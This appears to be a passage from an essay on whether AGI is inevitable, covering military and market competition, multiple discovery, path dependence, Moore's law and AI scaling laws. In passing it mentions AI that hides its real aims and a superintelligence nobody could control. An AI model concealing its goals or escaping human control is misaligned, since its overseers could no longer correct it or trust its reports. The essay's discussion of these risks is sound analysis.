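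Dafoe argues that competition shapes governments' choice of technology even though wars are rare and most governments are not about to be invaded, because people anticipate competition. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for an aeroplane to crash, and a government can likewise imagine a defeat and reform to avoid it. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. If leaders adopt a weapon when no enemy threatens them, Dafoe can say they foresaw one, while a critic can say they believed in military greatness. Dafoe acknowledges this methodological problem.

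The idea that competition drives technology is older than Dafoe's paper. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Precis* (2016) of *The Pursuit of Power*, the historian William McNeill attributed the faster technological development since about 1500 to the interaction of market competition and military force. Dafoe adds an explanation of how this can be true while the historians of bicycles are also right.

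### Japan after 1853

Dafoe's example of a society that deliberately went against what competition rewards is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. They restored a feudal order with the samurai at the top and kept most foreigners out. Dafoe says they also gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country lost the technology. He overstates the loss, since Japanese gunsmiths continued to make matchlocks throughout the period, but Japan did fall far behind Europe in weapons.

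In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived in Japan to open it to trade, bringing steamships that could move against the wind without sails. He demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags to use if they wanted a bombardment to stop, and said he would return with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868. The new government sent people abroad to learn Western industry, and within several decades Japan was a great power.

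Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggested that Japan could hold out for so long only because the sea protected it, and that a state on the Asian steppe would have had to respond to its neighbours much sooner. Dafoe concluded that Japan's choice could last only as long as Western countries chose not to force the issue. This is a good statement of soft determinism, though it still includes a choice made by the United States.

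China faced similar pressure. Jamison (2024), in *The Pacific's Civil War Inheritance*, describes how China, Japan, Peru and Chile all adopted weapons and expertise from the American Civil War when they felt threatened by North Atlantic navies. This fits Dafoe's mechanism well. But Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Meiji Japan then succeeded in modernising its state while Qing China failed. They start from the standard theory that threatened states build up their strength, and argue that states differ in their ability to adopt others' best practices.

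Dafoe can say that China suffered for its failure, since his fourth step allows a group either to adopt or to lose ground. But the mechanism then explains why holding out is harmful much better than it predicts what a particular country will do. Competition between countries also eliminates few of them. China lost wars and territory, and its dynasty fell, but it remained a country and industrialised later.

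The Japanese case is also about adoption. Perry's steamships already existed, so Japan could not have prevented them by declining to build its own. With AGI, the governments and companies under pressure include those that would have to build it first, and the rival systems they fear are still partly hypothetical.

### A test over two centuries

Judging how strong the pressure usually is requires evidence from more than one country. Milner and Solstad tested whether countries adopt technology faster when the world is more competitive in *Technological Change and the International System*. They gathered figures on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each country and year, they measured how quickly the number of units of each technology per person grew.

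They did not measure competition directly. They measured how far a few states dominated the world, on the theory that states face more challenges when power is evenly spread. Their index is

concentration = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)],

where n is the number of states and πᵢ is state i's share of the world's power resources, such as population, military spending, steel and energy. The index is 0 if every state has an equal share and 1 if a single state has everything.

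Behind the test is a model of a government that can support a new technology or block it. Established firms lobby against the technology and consumers lobby for it, but everyone wants the country to survive a dispute with another state. The government ends up choosing the level of support *s*, between 0 and 1, that maximises

3V(s; τ) + g_f(s) + g_c(s).

V is the security that comes from having the technology, and it counts three times because the government, firms and consumers all value it. The other terms are what firms lose and consumers gain from the technology itself. When τ, the competitiveness of the world, rises, security carries more weight and the best *s* increases. This is soft determinism because domestic interests still affect the choice, and in the equilibrium Milner and Solstad study, the government never sets *s* to 0 or 1.

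The data fit the prediction. The coefficient on concentration is −0.336, so a fall of one standard deviation (0.04) adds about 1.3 percentage points to the yearly growth in use, raising it from 4.26% to 5.6%, an increase of about 31%. This effect is larger than those of civil war, war between states, or a change of similar size in how democratic a country is. When Milner and Solstad dropped televisions and cash machines, which are little help in a conflict, the effect grew by about 20%. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

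The main estimate is less firm than its more than 82,000 observations make it look, because every country has the same concentration figure in a given year. That leaves only 188 years to compare, and neighbouring years resemble each other. When Milner and Solstad also ran the test on the 188 yearly averages, concentration alone accounted for about 40% of the variation in the global pace of adoption, but its coefficient shrank by about a third once they controlled for the spread of democracy. I trust the direction of the result more than the figure of 31%.

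Their case study shows how the pressure can work inside one parliament. When the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, Sweden's parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, though members had long known that railways could move troops. With Europe's peace breaking down, they soon agreed to pay, and a leading supporter compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, almost 15% of government revenue was spent on building railways. The case also shows how long domestic opponents can block a technology when other countries don't seem to pose a threat.

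Milner and Solstad studied how technologies spread after their invention, which is the most important limit on what their results show about AI. They found no link between concentration and the pace of invention for their twenty technologies. Their results support the claim that countries will hurry to copy an advanced AI system once a rival has one, but they are much weaker evidence that competition guarantees its invention.

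### When competition compels

Competition does not force every useful technology on everyone. Suppose a state is deciding whether to build something, and thinks its rival will build it with probability *p*. The state has reason to go ahead if

pL + (1 − p)G > C.

L is the loss a state avoids by building when its rival also builds, G is what it gains by being the only one to build, and C is the cost of building, including the danger to itself. Take the invented values L = 100, G = 10 and C = 30. If the state is 90% sure its rival will build, the expected benefit of building is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91, which is more than the cost, so it builds. If it thinks the chance is only 10%, the expected benefit is 19, which is less than the cost, so it holds back.

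The rival is making the same calculation, so with these figures the two states will race if they expect a race but not if they trust each other, although the technology is the same in both cases. If G is 50, trust is not enough, because each state would build even if it were certain the other would not. An agreement would then need inspectors, and penalties large enough to raise C above 50. Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition" describes a world without that kind of enforcement.

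Competition therefore compels a country to adopt a technology only if the advantage is large, arrives soon, and can't be obtained nearly as well in another way. If two economies start out equal and a technology makes your rival's grow one percentage point faster, yours will be about 18% smaller after 20 years, which a country may tolerate for the sake of something it values. If the gap is ten points, your rival's economy will be almost seven times the size of yours. Many people expect AGI to give an advantage more like the larger one, and if they are right, the pressure to build it will be unusually strong.

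But the advantage has to be real, or leaders have to believe it is. If MIRI is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, building one would not help anyone win a war or a market. G is then negative and C is enormous. A state that understood this would have no competitive reason to build one, whatever its rivals were doing, though it would have a strong reason to stop them. People who make such mistakes normally lose to their competitors, but in this case the harm would come too late for anyone to learn from it. So the race towards a fatal technology depends on error or disagreement about the danger, which evidence could reduce.

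### Can humanity get better at acting together?

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised a broader objection in a response to the Mechanize founders. He wrote that they deny large-scale agency could ever work differently from how it works now. He grants that humanity is not a very coordinated agent today, but thinks the trend is towards more deliberate action. A civilisation that could act on its intentions would be able to choose which of the possible technologies to develop. He sees a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build AI that makes human labour worthless.

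The objection also applies to the softer view. Dafoe's mechanism requires separate groups that no authority can hold to an agreement, and the size of such groups has changed enormously. Two neighbouring towns in modern France do not buy artillery to defend against each other, because one state governs both. Heilbroner similarly tied determinism to weak public control. Dafoe agrees that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era.

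Kulveit's trend is real over centuries, but he gives no reason to think it is fast enough. States took a very long time to form, often by conquest, while the AI systems at issue may arrive within years. His own work on gradual disempowerment also suggests that people may lose the power to enforce a common decision while they are still learning to make one.

Dafoe hopes AI itself may help. Two negotiators could each send an AI delegate into a sealed exchange that reveals only the final deal, so neither side has to give away its secrets. He also mentions a Google DeepMind experiment in which a language model drafted statements of common ground that did better than those written by people employed for the task. Neither idea has been tried on a dispute between great powers over weapons, where each side also has to check that the other is keeping its word.

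Dafoe even argues that coordination could matter more than alignment. If researchers had solved only 90% of alignment, a well-coordinated humanity could still avoid using AI where it was unsafe, but hostile great powers with perfectly aligned systems could end up in a devastating war. A hard determinist could not make this argument, because it assumes the outcome depends on whether people cooperate.

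### Dafoe's answer on agency

In the interview, Dafoe also addressed the complaint that describing AGI as inevitable deprives citizens of the agency to imagine alternatives. He replied that people who want to change history are badly served by "a naive model of what's possible". He said they should put their effort where it will have a lasting effect, rather than where the system will counteract it just as strongly.

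The answer is reasonable, but it works only if the model of what is possible is correct. An activist who wrongly thinks a treaty is feasible wastes some years, but governments that wrongly think it is hopeless may give up the only policy that would have worked. We cannot use Dafoe's theory to determine which mistake we are making, because the strength of the pressure depends partly on whether a treaty is possible.

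Dafoe advises looking for work that competition will not produce in time. People could have invented seat belts before cars, for example, but drivers waited decades for them. He acknowledges that this is difficult, because somebody has to find two workable paths and then foresee where each leads. Safety-minded researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI on people's judgements of its answers, but Dafoe thinks companies might have produced it anyway, perhaps two years later, because customers want AI that does as they ask. He would rather see effort go into problems that may become serious only when systems are very capable, such as AI that hides its real aims.

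### A premise that both sides could share

Competition is the best candidate for a premise that hopeful and fearful writers share. Mechanize's founders say societies cannot forgo a decisive advantage, and Amodei says market forces make AI's basic development seem inevitable. MIRI expects other companies to continue if a cautious one stops. The officials in *AI 2027* press on because they fear China, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people who refuse to hand work to AI to lose out to those who don't.

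None of this requires hard determinism. As with the five rival companies, one country that abstains from building AGI may barely change the odds that it gets built. But competition does not imply that the odds would also barely change if every capable country abstained and could check on the others. Mechanize's founders expect even a general ban to fail eventually, which requires an additional argument that no such agreement could hold.

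Competition also doesn't settle whether the result will be good. It favours whatever helps a group to compete, and the spread of farming suggests that this can leave most people worse off for thousands of years. Optimists have to add the premise that firms and states will still need to please people to win, while pessimists add that they won't need to, or that nobody will control what they build.

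## Whether inventions come in one fixed order

Competition can explain why an invention spreads, but somebody has to make it first. People who believe in a fixed path, including Mechanize's founders, support this part of their case mostly with multiple discovery, in which people independently make the same discovery or invention at about the same time. On 14 February 1876, for example, Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with his telephone only a few hours before Elisha Gray. Without Bell, we would probably still have had telephones, perhaps just as soon.

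### Lists of simultaneous inventions

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 cases in which people had independently made the same invention or discovery. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a summary of their paper, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, though nobody can know it in advance. They collected examples rather than drawing a sample, and Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed* quotes their remark that the list "could be extended considerably". The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that such lists show only that multiple discovery is possible. Measuring how common it is also requires counting the ideas that only one person had.

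The sociologist Robert Merton examined 264 cases and, as the historian John Hedley Brooke explains it, argued in 1961 that independent simultaneous discovery was the rule and that discoveries with a single author, or singletons, needed explaining. Scientists care a lot about publishing first, which suggests they expect somebody else to make the same discovery soon. On this view, a singleton occurs when one scientist publishes before others working towards the same discovery can finish. That may often be true, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because Merton can count both singletons and simultaneous discoveries in its favour.

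*Revolutions in Chemistry* quotes Merton's view that discoveries far apart in calendar time may still be simultaneous in "social and cultural time", depending on what each society already knew. *What's in a name?*, an article about a rediscovered idea in biochemistry, objects that the growth of knowledge does not explain why some rediscoveries come years or decades after the original. If discoveries can be inevitable even when they are made decades apart, multiple discovery is poor evidence about when an invention will arrive.

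The law professor Mark Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, says that separate teams invent almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions are often accidents. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, checked this in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He took the roughly 190 entries from 1800 to 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which wasn't compiled to show that multiple invention is common. For each entry, he looked for other people who had described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, seriously tried to build the invention, or succeeded or nearly succeeded, and he tried to leave out anyone who was copying.

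Potter found a rival effort of some kind for 105 of the inventions (55%), and more than one success or near-success for 72 (38%). The overall rate changed little between 1800 and 1970. These figures are high but far from "almost all", and they depend on many judgement calls. For instance, he counted Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent as an earlier transistor, although Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of his day.

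The list contains only inventions that turned out to matter, and ordinary research overlaps much less. Clancy cites a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, in which 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein structure in one databank, separate teams worked out the same or a closely related structure in 2.9% of cases. Disputes at the American patent office over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of patents.

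If the chance that somebody else will publish an idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, that chance falls to 12%. Clancy thinks the higher rate is plausible for important ideas because more people look for them, and the protein data support this. He worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

Computer searches can find more cases, but they have trouble telling whether the discoveries were independent. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) identified 18,417 papers as possible simultaneous discoveries. The researchers checked 80 of the most cited and confirmed 64, but in 30 of those the same people had published their finding more than once, which left 34 independent cases.

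### Simonton's chance model

Independent discoveries of the same thing can be common even if no particular discovery is bound to happen. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people who each reach up at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. About 368 apples will have one hand on them, 264 will have two or more, and 368 will have none.

The Poisson distribution describes this pattern. If many people each have a small, independent chance of making a discovery, the probability that exactly *k* of them make it is

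P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!,

where λ is the average number of discoverers per discovery. With λ = 1, nobody makes about 37% of the possible discoveries in the period, one person makes another 37%, and two or more people make the remaining 26%.

The psychologist Dean Simonton tested the model on Merton's list and on Ogburn and Thomas's. His *Abstracts 1-199*, which summarises his early papers, reports that the Poisson distribution predicted almost all the variation in how many multiples had two discoverers, three, and so on. The table compares Merton's 264 cases with the numbers that a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1 predicts for the same total.

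| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Poisson prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | fewer than 1 |

Simonton concluded that discoveries are not probable enough to avoid "a large proportion of total failures", or things that people could have discovered but did not. He later studied 789 scientists and inventors and 579 discoveries that more than one person had made independently. He found that chance was the best explanation, followed by the *zeitgeist* (the state of knowledge and culture at the time) and then individual genius.

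Potter's figures fit the model surprisingly well. With a mean of 1, the model predicts that somebody makes 63% of the possible inventions, and that about 42% of those (26 out of 63) have more than one inventor. Potter found more than one success or near-success in 38%. This rate of multiple invention doesn't prove that inventions are inevitable, because the model predicts a similar rate when more than a third of possible inventions go unmade.

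But the 37% is an extrapolation from discoveries that did happen, since nobody can count the ones that didn't. It depends on two assumptions that are probably false. One is that a discoverer's success does not affect anyone else's chances, but people usually stop working on a problem once they read the answer. If Merton was right that many singletons would have been discovered again had the first discovery not been announced, the true λ is higher than the lists imply, and fewer discoveries go unmade.

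The model also assumes that every discovery is equally easy to make, but the bottom row of the table suggests that some are easier than others. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same excess of discoveries with many discoverers in Merton's list, in Simonton's larger collection of 1,434 multiples, in protein structures, and in a set of influential papers. Suppose half of all possible discoveries attract a lot of attention and have a λ of 1.8, while the others have a λ of 0.2. The average is still 1, but people miss 17% of the first half and 82% of the second. These figures are invented, but they show how both sides could be right, since major inventions may be fairly certain to be made while minor ones depend heavily on luck.

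Li and colleagues go further and call breakthroughs inevitable. They count two papers as multiples if both displace the same earlier paper, meaning that later researchers cite the new paper instead of the old one. Like the older lists, though, their data contain only breakthroughs that somebody made. They accept that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs happen.

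Even the original model is more compatible with determinism than it may seem, because its 37% applies to a limited period. If λ stays at 1 in each period, only 14% of discoveries are still unmade after two periods and 5% after three. That fits the claim that a discovery will be made eventually, but not the claim that it will be made by a particular date. However, λ might not stay constant. Clancy points out that growing knowledge could make a missed idea easier to find, or that researchers might move on and never return to it.

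### What counts as the same invention

*Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) defines the term to cover cases where people independently arrive at a "similar" theory, form, model or invention. The number of multiples depends greatly on how similar they have to be. Potter lists photography as a multiple because Louis Daguerre and Henry Talbot both developed methods for it. But Daguerre's method produced a single image on a metal plate, while Talbot's produced a paper negative that could yield any number of prints.

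The more loosely we describe an invention, the more people count as its inventors, and the less we learn from knowing it was bound to appear. In computer science, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently reached much the same result about the limits of calculation, Church using a system of symbols and Turing an imaginary machine. Li and colleagues remark that we could have lived in a world where Church's framework dominated, and that science would still have advanced. That seems right, but people might have learned to think about computers rather differently.

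Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made one of the best-known modern cases for a fixed path in the chapter "Convergence" of his book *What Technology Wants* (2010). He also distinguishes between an idea and its details. He quotes the computer designer Danny Hillis, who says that tens of thousands of people may think of an invention at the same time, but only about one in ten gets past each step towards a working device. It may therefore be nearly certain that somebody will have the idea, but less certain which product people will end up using.

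On his blog, The Technium, Kelly separates two senses of "inevitable". An invention may be bound to exist at least once, as a prototype or demonstration, or bound to come into wide use. He thinks every possible invention is inevitable in the first sense, which he calls trivial, but people will widely adopt only a few. Arguments that AI will transform society depend on inevitability in the second sense. If a single prototype were a superintelligence that nobody could control, it would be enough for some arguments about catastrophe.

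### Societies that could not copy one another

Inventors in London and New York read many of the same journals, so they are not fully independent even when they do not copy one another. The Americas offer a better test because people there had almost no contact with the rest of the world for more than 10,000 years. Yet people on both sides of the oceans took up farming, made pottery, worked metals, built cities and separately invented writing. Kelly treats such parallels as evidence that technologies tend to appear in a similar order wherever people develop them, and Mechanize's founders make much the same point about the Aztecs and the Spanish.

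The parallels are real, but a few isolated regions make a very small sample, and the timing differed greatly. Smelted iron was widely used in the Near East by about 1000 BC, but nobody in the Americas had smelted it when Europeans arrived 2,500 years later. Some societies also did without inventions that look essential. The Incas governed an empire of millions with records kept on knotted cords. Matthijs Maas's *No True Scotland* gives the example of Cahokia, near modern St Louis, which developed a complex and powerful hierarchical society without writing. It also cites the stick charts that Pacific islanders used to learn navigation.

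Maas examines several ways a determinist might exclude these societies as not advanced enough to count, and rejects them all. Defining a "real" civilization as one with monuments, roads and writing makes it circular to say that all real civilizations converge on them. Judging societies by what they left behind is unfair to those that built in wood. In the second century, the Kushan rulers built wooden towers several hundred feet high at what is now Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down, and little is left to show what they looked like.

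The view Maas takes most seriously is that only developments leading to the industrial revolution matter. He quotes Heilbroner, who wrote in a later essay that the path of technology is easier to explain once the "economic force field" of capitalism guides it. Maas answers that historians disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, and therefore about which earlier technologies were necessary for it. This is a good reason to keep the older cases, but Heilbroner's point still limits what they can show. Cahokia proves that a complex society can exist without writing, but it doesn't prove that one could have continued without writing while competing with literate neighbours.

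Clancy describes two more recent separations. During the First World War, scientists received journals from enemy countries more than a year late, and the share of their citations going to the other side's work fell by 85%. The titles of papers from the two sides became less alike each year, which suggests that the scientists were moving to different subjects. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed fields that Americans had hardly touched. One Harvard mathematician had been stuck on a problem for 20 years before he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems.

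*Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) lists Cook's theorem, a central result about which problems computers can solve quickly, among the simultaneous discoveries. Stephen Cook proved it in North America, and Leonid Levin found it independently in the Soviet Union. Clancy suspects that important ideas are the most likely to be discovered in both places, but he knows of no systematic comparison.

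### What a technology tree shows

In the strategy game *Civilization*, players unlock inventions in a set order on a "tech tree". The writer Étienne Fortier-Dubois describes in Asterisk a historical version he built, with over 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 connections between them. He chose the entries by hand, mostly from Wikipedia, and included an invention if it gave people a new capability rather than just adjusting an existing design.

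A tree like this only partly supports Heilbroner's claim about sequence. Some inventions must come before others, but unrelated branches can advance in any order. For example, if two independent chains each contain five inventions in a fixed order, the ten inventions can appear in 252 orders (10! / (5! × 5!)).

Many of the connections in the tree are not requirements. In 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the revolving mechanism of a Colt handgun for a camera that could take pictures of Venus in quick succession. His device inspired another, which probably inspired Edison's movie camera. The revolver is therefore an ancestor of the movie camera, but people could probably have made films without first inventing the revolver. The tree shows how people reached an invention, and there may have been other ways to reach it.

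Some inventions appeared long after they became possible. People were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago and had used water clocks, which work on a similar principle to hourglasses, for much longer. But the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first fully mechanical clocks in Europe. This counts against the idea that people usually make an invention soon after it becomes possible, although the hourglass hardly gave anyone a decisive advantage.

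The tree cannot show how often this happens, or how often people invent the same thing twice. Fortier-Dubois usually includes only the first inventor, but makes exceptions when separate versions had different consequences, as with the three or four independent inventions of writing. He also says nobody can predict the next big technology by extrapolating from the tree. The cases Maas collects have the opposite bias, because he was looking for surprising divergence. Together, the two sources show that convergence and divergence both occur, but not in what proportion.

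### Refrigerators, machine tools, reactors and cars

Evidence about the *form* of inventions comes mostly from path dependence, in which early choices or accidents make later alternatives costly, so one design persists. Suppose a machine becomes 20% cheaper each time the total number built doubles. The first machine of design A costs $100. Design B starts at $80 and would always be cheaper than A after the same number had been built. If a government happens to order 16 of design A, the cost of A falls to about $41 after four doublings. The next customer will choose A at $41 over B at $80, and so will everyone after that, even though B would have cost only $33 if the government had ordered 16 of it instead.

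Household refrigerators are a standard example. An electric refrigerator uses a motor to compress the coolant, while a gas refrigerator uses a flame to drive ammonia out of water and has no moving parts to wear out or make noise. Both were on sale in the 1920s. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that the electric type won largely because of the companies behind it. General Electric also sold equipment to power companies, so it stood to gain if households used more electricity, and it could afford to spend heavily on development and advertising. Servel, the main American maker of gas refrigerators, was much smaller. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) likewise credits the influence of the electric power industry.

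*From The Frailest Thing* (2016) quotes the science writer Alice Bell, who concludes from the refrigerator that the history of technology is in many respects "a history of failed machines". But some machines fail because they are worse, and gas refrigerators generally use more energy for the same cooling. Many families were also getting electricity for their lights anyway. Cowan showed that the gas refrigerator was a serious alternative, but not that it would have won with equal funding, and households were going to get refrigerators whichever type won.

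In *Forces of Production* (1984), David Noble describes two ways engineers could automate metal-cutting machine tools after the Second World War, which differed in who controlled the work. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer specified the movements as numbers, usually in an office away from the shop floor. The United States Air Force paid for the development of numerical control at MIT and then bought machines for its contractors. Noble argued that managers liked numerical control partly because it took control away from machinists.

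The Air Force also had a technical reason. It wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves that a machinist could hardly cut accurately by hand, and a recording of the machinist's work would be no more accurate than the work itself. That reason is weaker for the many simpler parts that factories make, so Noble's explanation may be right for much of industry even if it is incomplete for aircraft.

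The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that nuclear power got locked into one design, the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons. The United States Navy chose this type for its submarines, which gave American manufacturers a head start. Government support then helped them sell it in Europe before makers of gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors had comparable experience. This history closely resembles the calculation with designs A and B.

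The main dispute is whether an alternative to the light-water reactor would have been better. Cowan thought light water might well be inferior, but nobody has built the alternatives on the same scale, so the costs are hard to compare. Britain kept building gas-cooled reactors for decades, had serious trouble with them, and eventually ordered a light-water reactor. The Soviet Union developed its own light-water reactors without American subsidies, which suggests the design had real advantages. But Canada has run heavy-water reactors successfully for decades. The case is good evidence that more than one kind of reactor was workable, but not that the world ended up with the wrong one.

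Electric cars are older than petrol cars, and in 1900 American manufacturers built more electric cars than petrol ones. In a 2021 paper, Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen studied data on about 36,000 American car models and concluded that the slow spread of electricity supply was a main reason petrol cars won out. In their model, electricity grids that spread 15 or 20 years earlier could have tipped the balance towards electric cars, mainly in and around cities.

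Any such estimate assumes that the rest of history would have stayed much the same. Petrol stores hundreds of times as much energy per kilogram as the lead-acid batteries of the time, an advantage for long-distance drivers that no electricity grid could remove. Dafoe's doubts about an earlier switch to electric cars concerned the 1920s, when petrol cars already dominated. Faster electrification before then was a realistic alternative in at least some places, such as London.

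### Inventors and policies

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy concludes that people can probably have a big effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but suspects that the major ones tend to appear eventually. This fits the evidence reasonably well. Electric cars, for example, came back about a century late. But the claim that major technologies eventually appear is the hardest part to check, because an invention that never appeared would leave no record.

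A more serious gap is that multiple discovery shows what happens when one inventor is missing, but a policy can affect all the inventors at once. Gray could replace Bell because both men were free to experiment with telephones and patent the results. In the chance model, λ is the number of people trying multiplied by each person's chance of success. If 3,000 researchers each have a 0.1% chance of making a discovery in a decade, λ is 3 and the probability that all of them miss it is 5%. If a law or a loss of funding leaves 300 researchers with the same individual chances, λ falls to 0.3 and the probability rises to 74%. The pattern is the same as with the five rival companies.

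If one group failed to invent AGI, there should be plenty of others who could, because its importance is obvious in advance and thousands of people are working on it. But they are doing so because investors and governments expect AGI to be valuable and keep funding their work.

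## Whether AI progress follows its own law or people's spending

Investors fund AI research partly because graphs of past progress lead them to expect more. Extending those graphs assumes that whatever caused the progress will continue. If the cause is something like a law of nature, the trend supports the development claim. If the cause is spending, the trend mostly reflects what people chose to pay for, and they could choose differently.

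### Moore's law

Moore's law is the best-known trend of this kind. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for ten more years. In 1975 he changed the rate to every two years. Chip-makers kept roughly to that pace for decades, so regularly that the trend can look like a property of silicon.

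Donald MacKenzie, co-editor of the reader on social shaping, argued in the 1990s that Moore's law was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. A firm that expects its rivals to double the number of components on a chip in two years has to aim for the same, because a slower design would be out of date when it reached the market. Equipment makers prepare for the same dates, and investors pay for new factories because they expect demand for the chips. From the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps of what each new generation of chips would need.

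Belief alone was not enough. Chip-makers also wanted processors to run ever faster, and Intel once expected to reach 10 gigahertz, but overheating stopped the rise at around 4 gigahertz in the mid-2000s. MacKenzie's argument is better at explaining why firms advanced in step than how far they could advance.

Steady growth in chip density has also required more and more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling the number of components on a chip had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If firms had kept their research staff at the old level, growth would probably have slowed long ago.

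### Kurzweil, Modis and the shape of the curve

Ray Kurzweil used Moore's law as a model for technology in general. As Fisher and Severini explain, he thinks each new technology's S-curve is steeper than the one before, so overall progress stays exponential. Theodore Modis objected that the whole sequence must eventually level off too, because nothing in nature grows exponentially forever.

Early data can't settle this. In the simplest S-curve, the growth rate at level *y* is

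r(1 − y/K),

where *r* is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is still 99% of its initial rate, and even at 10% of the ceiling it is 90%. Ordinary measurement error can hide a difference that small, so a curve with a distant ceiling looks almost the same as one with no ceiling at all.

Kurzweil and Modis both look for a natural pattern in the growth curve and leave out the people who fund the growth. Growth can level off because engineers reach a physical limit or because investors lose interest, and the curve looks similar in both cases.

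### What a scaling law says

AI researchers have found a regularity of their own, with better evidence behind it than Kurzweil's law. A language model learns by predicting text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. If developers keep the same kind of model, data and training method, the loss falls predictably as they use more compute. These relationships are called scaling laws. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the most influential, often called the Chinchilla law:

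L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model was, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other symbols are constants that the researchers estimated by training many models.

Training compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If developers divide compute well between a bigger model and more text, then on Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to about C^(−0.15). Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about 30% of the remaining avoidable loss.

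A scaling law is a conditional claim about roughly how much the error of a given kind of model will fall if somebody trains it with, say, ten times the compute. The equation has no term for who will buy the chips, and it would be just as true if nobody bought them. Similarly, Ohm's law related voltage, current and resistance in Edison's lighting system, but it didn't determine whether anyone would build the system.

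The law still affects people's choices, because it makes the result of a large purchase easier to predict. A company that can show its backers what the last tenfold increase achieved can more easily ask them to fund the next. This resembles MacKenzie's account of Moore's law, except that each equal step now costs many times more than the last.

### How much comes from compute

AI also improves when researchers find algorithms that need less compute to reach the same performance. "Effective compute" is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company uses four times as much compute and its algorithms become twice as efficient, its effective compute grows eightfold.

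Estimates of compute growth agree fairly well. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more. One estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is that algorithmic efficiency grows fivefold each year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 10. If compute grows fourfold each year, that interval means compute accounts for 38% to 67% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

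Training compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier in a study of 809 language models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the models' training compute with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They wanted to separate the effect of compute from advances shared across the field and from companies' private techniques. Between the first and last periods they studied, shared advances made training 7.5 times more efficient, while the compute used to train the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold.

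The 5,000-fold figure probably exaggerates compute's share, because it compares OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with Meta's Llama 70B, which was not the most compute-intensive model of its day. GPT-4.5 came out less than two years after Llama, so the increase is far above the 4 or 5 times a year found elsewhere. The data also end in March 2025, before much of the recent progress. Private techniques mattered much more for smaller models, where some developers used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others.

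Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that progress from better algorithms is only partly independent of spending. They trained small models with and without various innovations, and most innovations saved little compute. The large gains came from replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer, which is behind today's language models. Their LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder level.

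So the transformer gave larger gains to people who could afford larger models. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 2023 compute levels, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct. The extrapolation is long, since their largest transformer had about 29 million parameters and commercial models have many billions. But it suggests that some of what people call algorithmic progress comes from companies spending more on an existing idea.

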